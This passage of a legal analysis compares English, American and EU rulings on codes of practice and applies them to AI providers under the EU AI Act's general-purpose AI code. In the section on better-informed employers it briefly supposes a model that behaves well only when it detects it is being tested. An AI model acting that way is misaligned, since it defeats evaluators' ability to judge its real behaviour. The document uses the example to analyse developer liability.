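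Courts have accepted much weaker justifications for departing from a code where the duty is only to have regard to it. The Housing Act 1996 imposes such a duty on councils that house homeless people, and the code under that Act recommended giving applicants a reasonable time to consider an offer. Newham made families accept or refuse a home without seeing it, and told them it would cancel their bed-and-breakfast accommodation if they refused. The High Court thought this coercive and unfair. In *Khatun v Newham* (2004) the Court of Appeal accepted that the council had departed from the code but found the departure justified, according to the Law Gazette's *Duties to the homeless*. The council wanted to move families out of bed-and-breakfast rooms quickly. Families who accepted a home and then found it unsuitable could still ask for a review, according to Building's *Khatun v Newham LBC*. To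 justify the departure, Newham seems to have needed a sensible aim and some protection for the families, but far less evidence than Ashworth.

The wording of a statute is therefore an unreliable guide to how strictly a court will treat a departure. The paving guidance had no statutory wording behind it, and the mental health code now has the same "have regard" duty as the homelessness code. The judges were stricter where a departure could harm vulnerable people, where experts had written the guidance, and where national consistency mattered. A court that applied the same considerations to the AI code's Safety and Security chapter would probably want strong reasons for a departure, because the chapter deals with severe risks and independent experts drafted it.

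### Applying the test to an AI company

However, this test does not apply to an AI company. Burrows (2013), commenting on the Court of Appeal's ruling in the Tower Hamlets case, describes the need for a cogent reason as a principle for any public body that is subject to guidance from its supervising government department. Public bodies hold their powers for public purposes, so courts can examine how they reach decisions. A private company can usually make decisions for any reason it likes as long as it obeys the law, and English courts use codes differently when they judge whether it has obeyed the law. English rulings also do not bind the European Commission or the Court of Justice. A provider outside the AI code might still use *Munjaz* as an example of a successful justification when it writes the gap analysis that the Commission's guidelines suggest.

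Ashworth had to give reasons for departing from a code of practice, but under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, a provider that rejects the AI code only has to show that its alternative is adequate, without giving a reason for the rejection. The provider may also reject the whole code as a matter of company policy, which the Court of Appeal would not have allowed a hospital to do.

An AI provider faces a stricter test than Ashworth did. Lord Bingham refused to choose between two schools of psychiatric opinion, so Ashworth could win with a view that many experts rejected. The Commission has to choose, so a provider with a respectable minority view about safety testing could lose simply because the AI Office found the majority view more convincing.

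The provider in the earlier example tests its models with its own staff, although the code calls for outside evaluators. It should have little trouble showing that it considered the code, since a gap analysis covers each measure in turn. It could do better here than Ashworth, which presented much of its detailed justification in statements for the court. A gap analysis that the provider wrote when it chose its methods would be more credible than one it wrote after the AI Office began asking questions.

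Finding a reason specific to the company would be harder. Ashworth's best argument was that the mental health code was written with ordinary hospitals in mind. A leading AI developer can't make that argument about the Safety and Security chapter, which is meant for companies like it. The developer would need a narrower reason, such as a capability so dangerous that it could not safely give outsiders access to test it. That might justify keeping some tests in-house, but not all of them.

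Ashworth could also cite long experience with secluded patients and the lack of evidence that its policy had harmed anyone. The provider could show that its own staff had found the same faults in earlier models as outside evaluators. This would be worth including, though a new model may fail in ways that older ones did not. A record free of serious accidents would be much weaker evidence, because some of the code's systemic risks are catastrophes that might happen only once.

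Lord Bingham's point about Parliament would not help the provider at all, because the AI Act does not leave the final decision to providers.

The provider would also need a substitute for the outside evaluators. It could make its testers independent of the managers who want to release the model and require senior staff to review their findings, much as Ashworth brought in managers from other wards. But Ashworth kept an outside body informed when it removed some internal checks, and the Strasbourg court gave it credit for doing so. The provider would be removing an outside check, and more internal review is a poor substitute for that. Giving the AI Office full test results and early access to the model would be a closer substitute.

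The patient, a charity and the official watchdog could also challenge Ashworth's evidence in court, and the judges knew where the experts disagreed before they ruled. A provider sends its gap analysis to the AI Office, but Article 53(4) does not require the provider to publish it. Unless the provider does, the Office will have to find the weaknesses without help from outside critics.

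## English and American rulings on companies and individuals judged against a code

An English court judging a private company or an individual asks whether they met a legal duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care, and uses the code as evidence of what that duty required. A claimant can cite a breach as evidence of fault, and a defendant can cite compliance as evidence that it did enough. AI developers are private companies, so these cases are a closer guide to their position than *Munjaz*.

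### Road users who broke the Highway Code

A breach of the Highway Code can have very little effect on liability. In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), a woman and her companion were walking along a poorly lit street at night, sometimes stepping into the road because snow and slush covered the pavement. She was wearing dark clothes and had her back to the traffic when a car hit her. Lord Justice Stephenson assumed that she had broken three of the Code's rules for pedestrians, but the Court of Appeal held the driver entirely responsible.

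Stephenson said a perfect pedestrian would have crossed to the other pavement or walked facing the traffic with a lamp. But the law required only common sense, and he did not think the woman lacked it when she walked a few feet out in the road for about 20 yards to avoid the slush. Even if she had been careless, he would not have found that her carelessness really contributed to the accident. A breach of the Code therefore creates no presumption of negligence and does not by itself call for an explanation.

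Some practitioners give a breach more weight. Standing (2021), in *Vulnerable road users*, a set of slides by a barrister, describes a breach as prima facie evidence of negligence, meaning evidence that proves negligence unless it is rebutted. That is hard to reconcile with *Powell*, where Stephenson expected the driver to prove that the woman had been careless, without expecting her to prove anything.

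Judges still treat the Code as a good description of careful driving. In a 2011 High Court judgment published by The National Archives, the judge called it "a good starting point" and thought a reasonable motorist should usually try to follow it. The case concerned the rule that a driver should hold a steady speed while another car overtakes. A driver who breaks that rule and blocks the other car may have to pay a significant share of the damages after a collision.

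A rule carries less weight when it does not fit the situation. In *Lac and others v Clayton* (2009), three men were beside their damaged car on a flyover when another car came over the brow and hit them, killing one. The driver argued that under the Highway Code they should have moved somewhere safer. The trial judge thought that the Code applied only by analogy and that it was not obvious how the men could have followed it on a flyover. The Court of Appeal let his decision stand. In 2012 the High Court also found no fault in a 13-year-old girl hit by a car on an unlit country lane, although she wore earphones and no reflective clothing. The Court of Appeal gave the driver permission to challenge that finding, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Pedestrians, contributory negligence and the current state of the law* (2013).

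Public bodies benefit from the same approach when they are sued for damages. In 2013 the Court of Appeal held that judges should not treat codes on highway maintenance as mandatory standards from which a council may depart only if it shows a positive reason. St John's Chambers' *Devon County Council v TR* (2018), a note from the barristers who acted against the council, lists this as the first key point of the case. Newham had needed cogent reasons for its tactile paving, but in that case the court was reviewing whether the council's decision was lawful. The weight of a code therefore depends on the type of proceedings as well as on who the defendant is.

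### The burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions

A code can help a prosecutor more than a claimant. Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, if the prosecutor proves that an employer departed from an approved code, the employer may have to show that it complied with the law in some other way. In many prosecutions, however, the employer would have a good deal to prove even without a code.

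Lord Clarke explained the burden of proof under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), citing an earlier House of Lords ruling, *R v Chargot* (2008). The Act requires employers to ensure people's health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer that fails to achieve that result is in breach unless it can show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The prosecutor must still show a material risk, because the Act does not aim to remove every danger from working life.

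In the earlier example, an approved code recommends a guard that cuts a machine's power. Once the prosecutor has proved that the machine exposed workers to a serious risk, the employer has to show that it could not reasonably have done more. The code makes this difficult because its recommendation suggests that employers could fit such a guard. Section 17 makes the most difference when the prosecution concerns a narrower requirement that puts no such burden on the employer.

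A provider that rejects the AI code is in a somewhat similar position to the employer in *Chargot*, because Article 53(4) already requires it to show that its own methods are adequate.

A code with no special status can also affect enforcement. In 1978 a minister told the House of Commons that inspectors used a government code on workplace noise, which was older than the 1974 Act, to interpret section 2 of that Act (Hansard, 1978). The employers in *Baker* later relied on the same code in their defence.

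### Extra compensation for breaching the Acas code

Employment tribunals can add up to 25% to an award for an unreasonable breach of a code. The leading appeal on how to choose the percentage is *Slade v Biggs*. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the employer failed to pay two women correctly and ignored their grievances, and it withheld statutory maternity pay from one of them and insisted that she resign. The tribunal found that the men responsible had acted vindictively, and it added the full 25% to both women's awards.

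The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the increase. It rejected the idea that tribunals should keep the maximum for exceptional cases, because Parliament had chosen the range and meant tribunals to use all of it. Parliament had also cut the maximum from 50% to 25%, which suggested that it had already considered what was proportionate in the most serious cases. Wilkin Chapman's *The Acas Code of Practice* (2022) sets out the four questions that the appeal tribunal recommended for future cases:

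1. Is it just and equitable to increase the award at all?
2. If so, what percentage is just and equitable, up to 25%?
3. Does the increase overlap with other parts of the award, such as compensation for injury to feelings?
4. Is the resulting sum disproportionate and, if so, how should the tribunal adjust it?

An increase of 15% would raise an award of £40,000 to £46,000, and the maximum of 25% would raise it to £50,000. If £10,000 of the original award was for distress, and the tribunal had set that figure partly because the employer ignored a grievance, increasing that part again for the same failure would punish the employer twice. The tribunal might then apply the 25% only to the other £30,000, for a total of £47,500.

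The final question matters most when the award is large. On an award of £400,000, even a 10% increase adds £40,000. Thompsons Solicitors, a trade union law firm, reports that a later appeal confirmed that tribunals should consider the size of the award when choosing the percentage.

An employer cannot avoid the increase by following a procedure only for show. In *Rentplus UK Ltd v Coulson* (2022), the tribunal found that the procedure the employer followed before dismissing an employee was a total sham. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld an increase of 25%, the same as in *Slade*, where the employer had ignored the grievances. A developer that signed the AI code and filed the documents without doing the work behind them should expect no more leniency.

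The Commission would also find the question about overlap useful when it sets a fine under the AI Act. If it fined a provider for failing to test a model properly, and then increased the fine because the provider had promised in the code to run those tests, it would be counting the same failure twice.

### Noise in the knitting factories

*Baker* shows how far a company can rely on a code it followed. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For the next 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 to 86 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and suffered slight hearing loss. The trial judge valued her claim at £5,000. Hers was one of seven test claims against four companies, and the other six failed because the claimants could not show that their work had damaged their hearing.

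The employers based their defence on the code that the Department of Employment had published in 1972. Under the code, noise should not exceed 90 decibels for workers exposed to it for eight hours a day. Above that limit, employers were to reduce the noise or, if they could not, provide ear protectors. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, 90 decibels carries about three times as much sound energy as 85. The code warned that people vary in their susceptibility and that the limit was not "guaranteed to remove all risk", and it described 90 decibels as the maximum acceptable level, not a desirable one.

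Employers therefore knew, or should have known, that some workers would lose some hearing even at noise levels below the 90-decibel limit. The trial judge, Judge Inglis, still held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. The guidance was official and clear, engineers routinely advised their clients to meet the limit, and inspectors concentrated on the many people who worked in louder places. That changed when a government consultation in 1987 and 1988 publicised a new European directive that required employers to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels. Inglis gave employers two years to act, so an ordinary employer could be liable in negligence only from 1 January 1990.

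The table shows when each company became potentially liable in negligence for noise between 85 and 90 decibels. The Court of Appeal made these dates earlier, and the UK Supreme Court reversed that change by three votes to two.

| Company | Trial judge, 2007 | Court of Appeal, 2009 | Supreme Court, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy Warwick | 1 January 1990 | January 1988 | 1 January 1990 |
| Quantum (Mrs Baker's employer) | 1 January 1990 | Late 1983 | 1 January 1990 |
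| Courtaulds and Pretty Polly | Start of 1985 | Late 1983 | Start of 1985 |

Lord Mance, Lord Dyson and Lord Saville formed the majority. Lord Mance said the statistics gave no natural place to draw a line. Among 60-year-olds with 40 years' exposure, noise of 86 decibels added about 6 percentage points to the risk of a given level of hearing loss, compared with about 5 at 85 decibels and 4 at 84. Somebody had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The experts who wrote the code had done so, and an employer was entitled to accept their answer.

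Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke thought that employers should have acted in the 1970s. Lord Kerr read the code as a warning that lower noise levels would harm a minority of workers, and he called it "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". Employers could use a British Standard published in 1976 to estimate how many people they were harming, and ear protectors were affordable. He particularly criticised an engineer who admitted advising employers on how to comply with the code but not on how to avoid foreseeable harm. Lord Saville replied that the dissenters were relying on hindsight.

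The majority also used the code to interpret a statute. Section 29 of the Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal had thought a workplace was either safe or not, whatever people believed at the time, and would have made the employers liable under the Act from January 1978. The Supreme Court held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the period, and that an up-to-date official code is strong evidence of both. Words in the AI Act such as "adequate" and "state of the art" seem open to the same approach.

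Employers and insurers welcomed the ruling as a victory for common sense, but in *Factory fit* O'Leary, who was one of Mrs Baker's barristers, considers parts of it unsatisfactory for both sides. In *Noise-induced hearing loss at Supreme Court*, Cetnik and Keen, whose firm had acted for Pretty Polly, expected the ruling to affect claims well beyond deafness.

An AI provider would find the defence harder to use. Judge Inglis could compare a factory's noise with a 90-decibel limit, and the government had in effect told employers that the risk below that limit was acceptable. The AI code's Safety and Security chapter has no equivalent limit. Each provider writes its own risk framework, so although it can show that it followed the recommended process, it cannot as easily claim that anyone else approved the amount of risk it took.

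Lord Dyson also listed circumstances in which following a code would not be a defence. Heavy lobbying might have lowered its standards, everyone in an industry might have become resigned to the danger, or the code might have fallen behind the science. None of these applied in *Baker*, because an expert committee had written the noise code carefully and scientists' understanding of the risk hardly changed for the next two decades. The AI code is more open to the last objection, because it dates from July 2025 and developers have released much more capable models since then.

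### Why better-informed employers were liable earlier

Courtaulds and Pretty Polly lost the protection of the code five years before the ordinary employers because they understood the risk better. Both sides in *Baker* accepted a test from a 1968 case, *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold*. Under that test, an employer may follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but must keep reasonably up to date as knowledge develops. An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the usual precautions.

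The companies' own documents showed what they knew about the risk. In early 1983 Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for anyone working in 85 to 90 decibels. The company had also opposed a European proposal for an 85-decibel limit because of the cost, without denying that such noise was harmful. At Pretty Polly, a table in a memorandum of December 1982 put the risk of hearing damage at 85 decibels at 1% after five years and 10% after 40. According to the memorandum, nobody should work in more than 80 decibels if the company wanted no risk at all.

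Guy Warwick, by contrast, was a small company, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the code. It still received the same protection as an employer that had studied the code, because the code was evidence of what a reasonable employer would have done. Judge Inglis admitted that it was unattractive to treat companies with safety departments more harshly than those that "wallow in relative ignorance", but he thought this followed inevitably from a test based on what each employer understood.

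Lord Mance disagreed. He accepted that a company should do more if its research produces new knowledge, but Pretty Polly's table came from a published international standard and Courtaulds had discovered nothing new about the risk. The two companies had only formed a more cautious opinion than other employers about what to do. He thought the judge was blaming them for going further than the rest of the industry but not far enough. Lord Dyson replied that once the companies had decided the code's limit was no longer acceptable, they had to act on that decision. Lord Saville agreed with both judgments, and the two dissenters would have made every employer liable earlier. Lord Mance therefore had no majority on this point, and the judge's decision stood.

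The disagreement matters for AI developers, which usually know far more about their own models than the people drafting a code could. Suppose a model passes every test that the AI code recommends, but the developer's researchers then discover that it behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. This is new knowledge about a particular product, so Lord Mance and Lord Dyson would both expect the developer to act on it. The test results would be a poor defence, because the developer knew that they did not show how the model behaves outside tests.

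A harder case is a developer whose safety team reads the same public research as everyone else and concludes in a memo that the code is too lenient about cyberattacks. If the managers do nothing, the team's conclusion would count against them under Lord Dyson's reasoning. Lord Mance would ask whether the team had found any new facts. Given *Baker*, the developer should assume that Lord Dyson's stricter view could prevail, and that a claimant would put the memo before the court.

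This gives companies some reason not to investigate, or at least not to write down what they find. The *Stokes* test weakens that incentive because it also covers what an employer ought to know. The AI Act goes further for the most capable models by requiring providers to evaluate them and assess systemic risks. A provider that avoided research that might reveal problems could breach those duties before its models had harmed anyone.

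A better-informed developer may also have less time to act. Judge Inglis gave all the employers two years, but Lord Mance remarked that Courtaulds had already surveyed its factories, so about nine months would have been enough if its liability had started with the later consultation. Two years would be a very long time for a company that can restrict access to a model or withdraw it within days.

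### Tugs without radios

*The T. J. Hooper* (Learned Hand, 1932), an American appeal ruling, gave much less weight to an industry's normal practice. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale blew up, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed an evening forecast of stronger winds that would have given them reason to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater.

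Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, according to the extract Whitney reproduces for an economics course. The others left their crews to bring their own. The court held that tugs without reliable sets were unseaworthy, whatever the rest of the industry did. "Courts must in the end say what is required," Hand wrote, as quoted in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*. The tugs' owner had to share the loss with the owner of the barges, which had leaked badly and had defective pumps.

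The ruling conflicts with *Baker* less than it might appear to. The tug owners sailed without radios out of habit, and nobody had weighed the danger against the cost of buying them. The knitting companies were following official advice from experts who had considered the risk. English law also does not excuse a clearly bad practice, and Lord Kerr's argument about cheap ear protectors is close to Hand's about radios.

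An AI developer therefore has a better defence if it followed a code than if it only did what its competitors did. *The T. J. Hooper* suggests that an American court could find every leading developer at fault if they all left out the same inexpensive safeguard. A developer that followed the AI code would be in a stronger position, unless the missing safeguard was so obvious that any sensible company would have adopted it without a code's recommendation.

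### Disputes that never reach a judge

Most legal disputes settle before a judge rules on them. A company that has plainly broken a code has good reason to pay early, and claimants have good reason to drop a case against a company that plainly followed one. The cases that reach judgment therefore tend to be those where the code left room for argument, as in *Powell* and *Baker*. Anyone who reads only the judgments will probably underestimate how often a code decides the outcome.

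*Baker* went to the Supreme Court over a claim worth £5,000 because the result would affect many others. Once the court had fixed the dates, lawyers and insurers could use them to settle later claims, and those settlements do not appear in the law reports. There is even less evidence about the noise code from criminal cases because, according to counsel in *Baker*, there had been few prosecutions, if any, under section 29 of the Factories Act.

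Evidence at the *Baker* trial shows some of what the code did outside the courts. In 1975 a factory inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly, one below the limit, and recommended no action. Inspectors also visited Guy Warwick from time to time, but a manager there recalled that they never mentioned noise. The code governed the inspector's decision at Pretty Polly but had no effect at Guy Warwick, and the judgment does not indicate which was more typical.

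## Rulings of the EU courts on non-binding instruments

A provider that the Commission fines under the AI Act can ask the General Court of the European Union to cancel or reduce the fine, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under the EU treaties, regulations, directives and decisions are binding, while recommendations and opinions are not. The Commission and EU agencies also publish notices, communications and guidelines, which the treaties do not list. The Court of Justice has had to decide how national courts should treat such documents and when the institution that published one must follow it.

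### Guidance that national courts must consider

Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian who had worked in Belgium, blamed a hand disorder on the vibration of a pneumatic drill. In 1983 he asked Belgium's Occupational Diseases Fund to recognise it as an occupational disease, but the Fund refused because it was not on the Belgian list. A medical expert thought the disorder might be covered by a European list that the Commission had recommended to member states in 1962. The labour tribunal in Brussels asked whether Grimaldi could rely on the European list directly, since more than 25 years had passed since the recommendation.

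The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989) that a worker could not claim rights in a national court under a Commission recommendation listing occupational diseases. The Commission had not intended the recommendation to be binding, and the long delay in implementing it did not change its legal effect. But national courts must take recommendations into consideration when they decide disputes, especially if a recommendation supplements binding European rules or helps to interpret national ones. A Belgian judge could therefore use the European list to resolve a doubt about Belgian law, but not to override it. The Court also held that judges must look at a measure's content, because an institution cannot change its legal nature by giving it a different name.

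The AI code is meant to supply detail that Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act leave out. A national judge deciding what those articles require would therefore probably have to consider the code, though not follow it. The weakness in this argument is that the Commission issued the 1962 recommendation itself, whereas independent experts wrote the AI code and the Commission assessed it afterwards.

### Guidelines that limit the Commission's own discretion

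In the 1990s several manufacturers of district heating pipes ran a cartel. The Commission calculated their fines using a method it had published only after the cartel ended and it had heard the companies' defence. The companies objected that it had previously based fines on sales of the product concerned, and some said they had decided to cooperate with the investigation on that understanding.

In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the Court of Justice held that an institution that publishes guidelines and announces that it will apply them "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If it then departs from them, it may breach the principles of equal treatment or protection of legitimate expectations. The court had already held that an administration needs reasons compatible with equal treatment to depart from its internal staff rules in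 an individual case. It thought this applied even more strongly to guidelines addressed to businesses. The EU courts repeated the test in two later judgments quoted by Competition Policy International, *Archer Daniels* and *JCB Service*.

The pipe manufacturers still lost. The Commission may raise fines whenever competition policy requires it, so the manufacturers had no right to expect it to keep using the old method. The court accepted that the ban on retroactive punishment covers a change in fining guidelines, but it found that careful businesses with legal advice could have foreseen this change.

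The companies had a better argument about the Leniency Notice, in which the Commission offered lower fines to cartel members that cooperated. The notice created a legitimate expectation because the Commission had acknowledged in the text that it would. But the Court of Justice held that companies could expect only a certain percentage off the fine, not a particular method of calculation or final amount. Two companies that had cooperated while the notice was still a draft could not rely on the draft.

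The court considered a different kind of guideline in its *Judgment in Case C-526/14* (2016), known as *Kotnik*. In 2013 five Slovenian banks were short of capital. Under the Commission's Banking Communication, a state that wanted to rescue a bank normally had to make shareholders and subordinated creditors take losses first. (Subordinated creditors earn a higher return because they are among the last to be repaid if a bank fails.) Slovenia wrote off their investments, and some of the investors challenged the law that allowed it. Slovenia's Constitutional Court asked whether the Communication bound member states.

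The Court of Justice ruled that the Communication did not bind member states. As a general rule the Commission had to approve aid that met its published criteria, but a state could still propose aid that did not meet them and argue that its circumstances were exceptional. The Commission could not give up its discretion by publishing guidelines, so it had to examine the state's argument and give reasons if it refused. Slovenia was therefore legally free to ignore the Communication, but doing so was a serious risk in practice, because the Commission could declare the aid unlawful and Slovenia badly needed it.

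Under the reasoning in *Kotnik*, if an AI provider rejected the code, the Commission could not dismiss its safety measures merely because they differ from the code's. The Commission would have to examine them and explain why they were inadequate. Like Slovenia, though, the provider would bear the risk of an unfavourable decision.

National authorities are freer than the Commission to depart from the Commission's notices. SNCF, the French state railway, and Expedia set up an online agency to sell train tickets, and the French competition authority found that their agreement restricted competition. As JD Supra recounts, Expedia argued that the partners' market shares fell within the safe harbour of a Commission notice on agreements of minor importance. The Court of Justice held in *Expedia Inc. v. Autorité de la concurrence and Others* (2012) that the French authority could act even against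 agreements below the notice's thresholds, because the notice limited only the Commission.

Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General, whose role is to advise the court before it rules, had proposed as a compromise that national authorities should have to consider the notice and give reasons for diverging from it. Sanchez-Graells, in *This is not (well, yes) binding, but (maybe) you can disregard it*, accused her of contradicting herself within ten paragraphs. The court instead held that national authorities may take the thresholds into account but do not have to.

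The ruling on the Commission's notice on minor agreements is hard to reconcile with *Grimaldi* unless the two documents at issue had different purposes. In the notice, the Commission described how it would use its own enforcement powers. In the 1962 recommendation at issue in *Grimaldi*, it proposed rules for member states to adopt. On this view, a national court should consider the AI code, which supplements the Act, but may disregard what the Commission has said about its enforcement priorities. The Commission wrote in its guidelines on general-purpose models that the guidelines do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. A data protection authority could therefore penalise a provider for something the AI Office had accepted.

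### What signatories can hold the Commission to

The Commission has promised signatories less than it promised cartel members in the Leniency Notice. The table compares four statements from its guidelines, two of which concern the code directly.

| Subject | The Commission's wording | What a provider could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of providers that adhere to the code | It "will focus" on monitoring their adherence | A different emphasis in supervision, but no immunity from other investigations |
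| Fines for providers that implemented commitments in the code | It "may take into account" those commitments, "depending on the specific circumstances" | Consideration of the commitments, but not necessarily a lower fine |
| Inconsistent methods among outside evaluators | It "plans to take into account" that their field is still developing | Some patience in the early years |
| Retraining of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | Providers "are not required" to do it where it is impossible or disproportionate | Protection from a demand to retrain, if the provider discloses and justifies the gap |

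In *Kotnik* the Court of Justice described assurances that create a legitimate expectation as "precise, unconditional and consistent". Only the statement on retraining comes close to meeting that description, and it benefits all providers of older models, whether or not they signed the code. The promise to "focus" on adherence is firm but imprecise. The statement on fines is neither precise nor unconditional, and the guidelines include a general warning that the Commission will always assess cases individually.

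Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to consider a signatory's commitments, and the Commission cannot make this optional by writing "may" in its guidelines. If it fined a signatory without mentioning those commitments, the signatory could rely on Article 101 to argue that the decision ignored a required factor.

The Commission must also give reasons when its guidelines expressly allow flexibility. Point 37 of its 2006 guidelines on competition fines lets it depart from its usual method if the particularities of a case or the need for deterrence justify it. It must still explain which factors it considered and how it weighed them, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission must provide adequate statement of reasons*. The competition guidelines contain a detailed method, so a court can see when the Commission has abandoned it. The AI guidelines, however, contain no formula for reducing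 a fine, so a departure would be difficult to prove.

If the Commission fined two signatories for similar security failures but gave only the first credit for implementing the code, the second could demand an explanation under the principle of equal treatment. A court would probably accept the explanation that the second signatory had implemented the relevant commitments late or only on paper. The second signatory could not insist on the same percentage reduction either, because the court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* that a reduction in one case does not fix the rate for later ones.

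Signatories' clearest assurance, the promise to presume good faith during the code's first year, has expired. A signatory could still cite the promise if the Commission tried to hold incomplete implementation during that year against it, but the promise would not be a defence for a failure that continued afterwards.

The Commission also reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines, and after *Dansk Rørindustri* a provider would struggle to argue that a stricter approach was unforeseeable. The provider would have a stronger case if the Commission left the guidelines in force but ignored them in a single decision.

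A provider may reject the code without giving a reason, but the Commission needs a reason to depart from its guidelines. The provider still has the harder task, because it must show that its alternative is adequate. The Commission only has to give reasons that a court finds sound and consistent with its treatment of others, which is easier when the commitments in its guidelines are vague.

### Comply-or-explain guidelines for banks

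In 2016 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers. The guidelines recommended, for example, that a bank identify a product's intended customers and test the product before launch. Under the regulation that created the agency, banks and national supervisors must "make every effort to comply" with its guidelines. A supervisor that does not intend to comply has to tell the agency why.

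The French supervisor announced in 2017 that it would comply with the guidelines and that they applied to the institutions it supervised. The French Banking Federation asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the announcement, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers.

In *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court of Justice held that guidelines issued by the European Banking Authority (EBA) had no binding legal effects. Most of the wording was not mandatory, supervisors could depart from the guidelines if they gave reasons, and banks could at most be required to report whether they complied. The legislature had given the EBA "a power to exhort and to persuade". Nobody could therefore bring an action for annulment, the direct route for challenging an EU measure, against the guidelines.

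But the Court of Justice could still review the guidelines when a national court asked it to. The Federation did not have to show that the guidelines affected it directly and individually, which most annulment actions would have required. The review was strict because the legislature had defined the agency's powers precisely. The Court observed that non-binding guidelines could lead supervisors to press banks to change their practices significantly. Allowing the agency to issue them on any subject would upset the division of powers among the EU institutions.

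The Court of Justice upheld the guidelines, although Advocate General Michal Bobek had considered them invalid. He had also proposed that national courts should be able to refer questions about the validity of non-binding acts, according to a press release from the court. *Review of Non-Binding Legal Acts (EBA Guidelines)*, a commentary in the European Business Law Review, criticises the court's reasoning as "rather ambiguous". The Federation later challenged other guidelines in France, but according to Quelhas in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*, the Conseil d'État did not refer that case to the Court of Justice. A company that wants this kind of review therefore depends on a national court to refer its case.

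An AI provider that departs from the code must demonstrate adequate alternatives, whereas a bank that departed from these guidelines only had to report whether it complied. This duty does not necessarily make the code binding, because it comes from Article 53(4) of the AI Act. A provider that objects to the duty would have to challenge the Act.

### Recommendation, harmonised standard or neither

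The AI code could be treated as a kind of recommendation because it is voluntary and explains how to meet duties found elsewhere. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes it as a non-binding document offering guidance on the technical side of those duties. Treating it as a recommendation would bring it within *Grimaldi* without giving providers or claimants any new rights. It would also match the legislature's statement in July 2026 that codes have limited legal effect. But companies do not usually sign recommendations, and the AI Act gives those that adhere to the code a recognised way to demonstrate compliance.

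A harmonised standard has a stronger status, even though a private body writes it. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone containing pyrite, which had swelled and damaged a building in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it had jurisdiction to do so because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had initiated and monitored the drafting of the standard under a directive, and the standard took legal effect only when the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Yet the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken the contract.

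The AI code came about in a similar way. The legislature provided for it, the AI Office organised the drafting, and providers can rely on it because the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that a harmonised standard owes its legal effect to its citation in the Official Journal and not to its own text. The adequacy assessment has a comparable effect for the code. On this argument, the Court of Justice could interpret the code, and its interpretation would apply throughout the EU.

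The main objection is that only a standard brings a presumption of conformity, which, according to Bisconti and Galisai, spares a company from having to defend its own approach "line by line". MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes the Commission's former power to approve the code by implementing act. Had the Commission used that power, the code might have moved closer to a standard.

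The remaining view is that the code is a form of co-regulation, in which companies make voluntary commitments backed by a public authority. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), an article written before the final text appeared, traces the code to earlier European experiments with self-regulation. Sceptics often dismissed those earlier codes as poor substitutes for law, until EU legislation on unfair commercial practices gave some of them regulatory backing. The article also argues that ambiguities in the AI Act leave the AI Office substantial discretion over how the code works.

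*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) similarly finds that the separate code on marking AI-generated content is not conclusive evidence of compliance and creates no presumption, but has a "privileged practical position". This description fits the AI code at least as well, since the Act gives that code more support.

The co-regulation view is the most convincing because it accounts for both the signatures and the missing presumption. It is less helpful to a judge, because the EU courts have no settled rules for co-regulation. They would probably borrow from older cases, using *Grimaldi* if a national court asked how much attention to pay to the code and *James Elliott* if it asked what a disputed measure in the code meant.

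### Challenging the adequacy assessment

The Commission published its assessment of the AI code as an opinion, according to CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. An opinion is not binding under the treaties, but the courts look at an act's substance when deciding whether it has legal effects. A challenger could argue that the assessment has such effects because providers may rely on a code only if the Commission has found it adequate. The Commission could reply that the assessment requires nobody to do anything, and that the duties of a company outside the code come from the Act.

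A challenger would have a better argument if the Commission reversed its favourable assessment. Signatories would then lose their recognised way of demonstrating compliance, and the Commission might impose common rules on everyone. This would change the signatories' legal position much more clearly than a favourable assessment changes that of a company that never wanted to sign.

A company normally has about two months to bring an action for annulment, so the period for contesting the August 2025 assessment ended that autumn. A new assessment would start a new period.

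A provider could still raise the issue in an appeal against a fine. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the companies were allowed to argue that the fining guidelines were unlawful, because the Commission had applied them in the decision under appeal. If the Commission fined a provider for falling short of the code, the provider could likewise argue that the code demands more than Article 55 does and that the Commission should not have found the code adequate. But it may only need to argue that the Act does not require the missing measure, since only a breach of the Act can lead to a fine.

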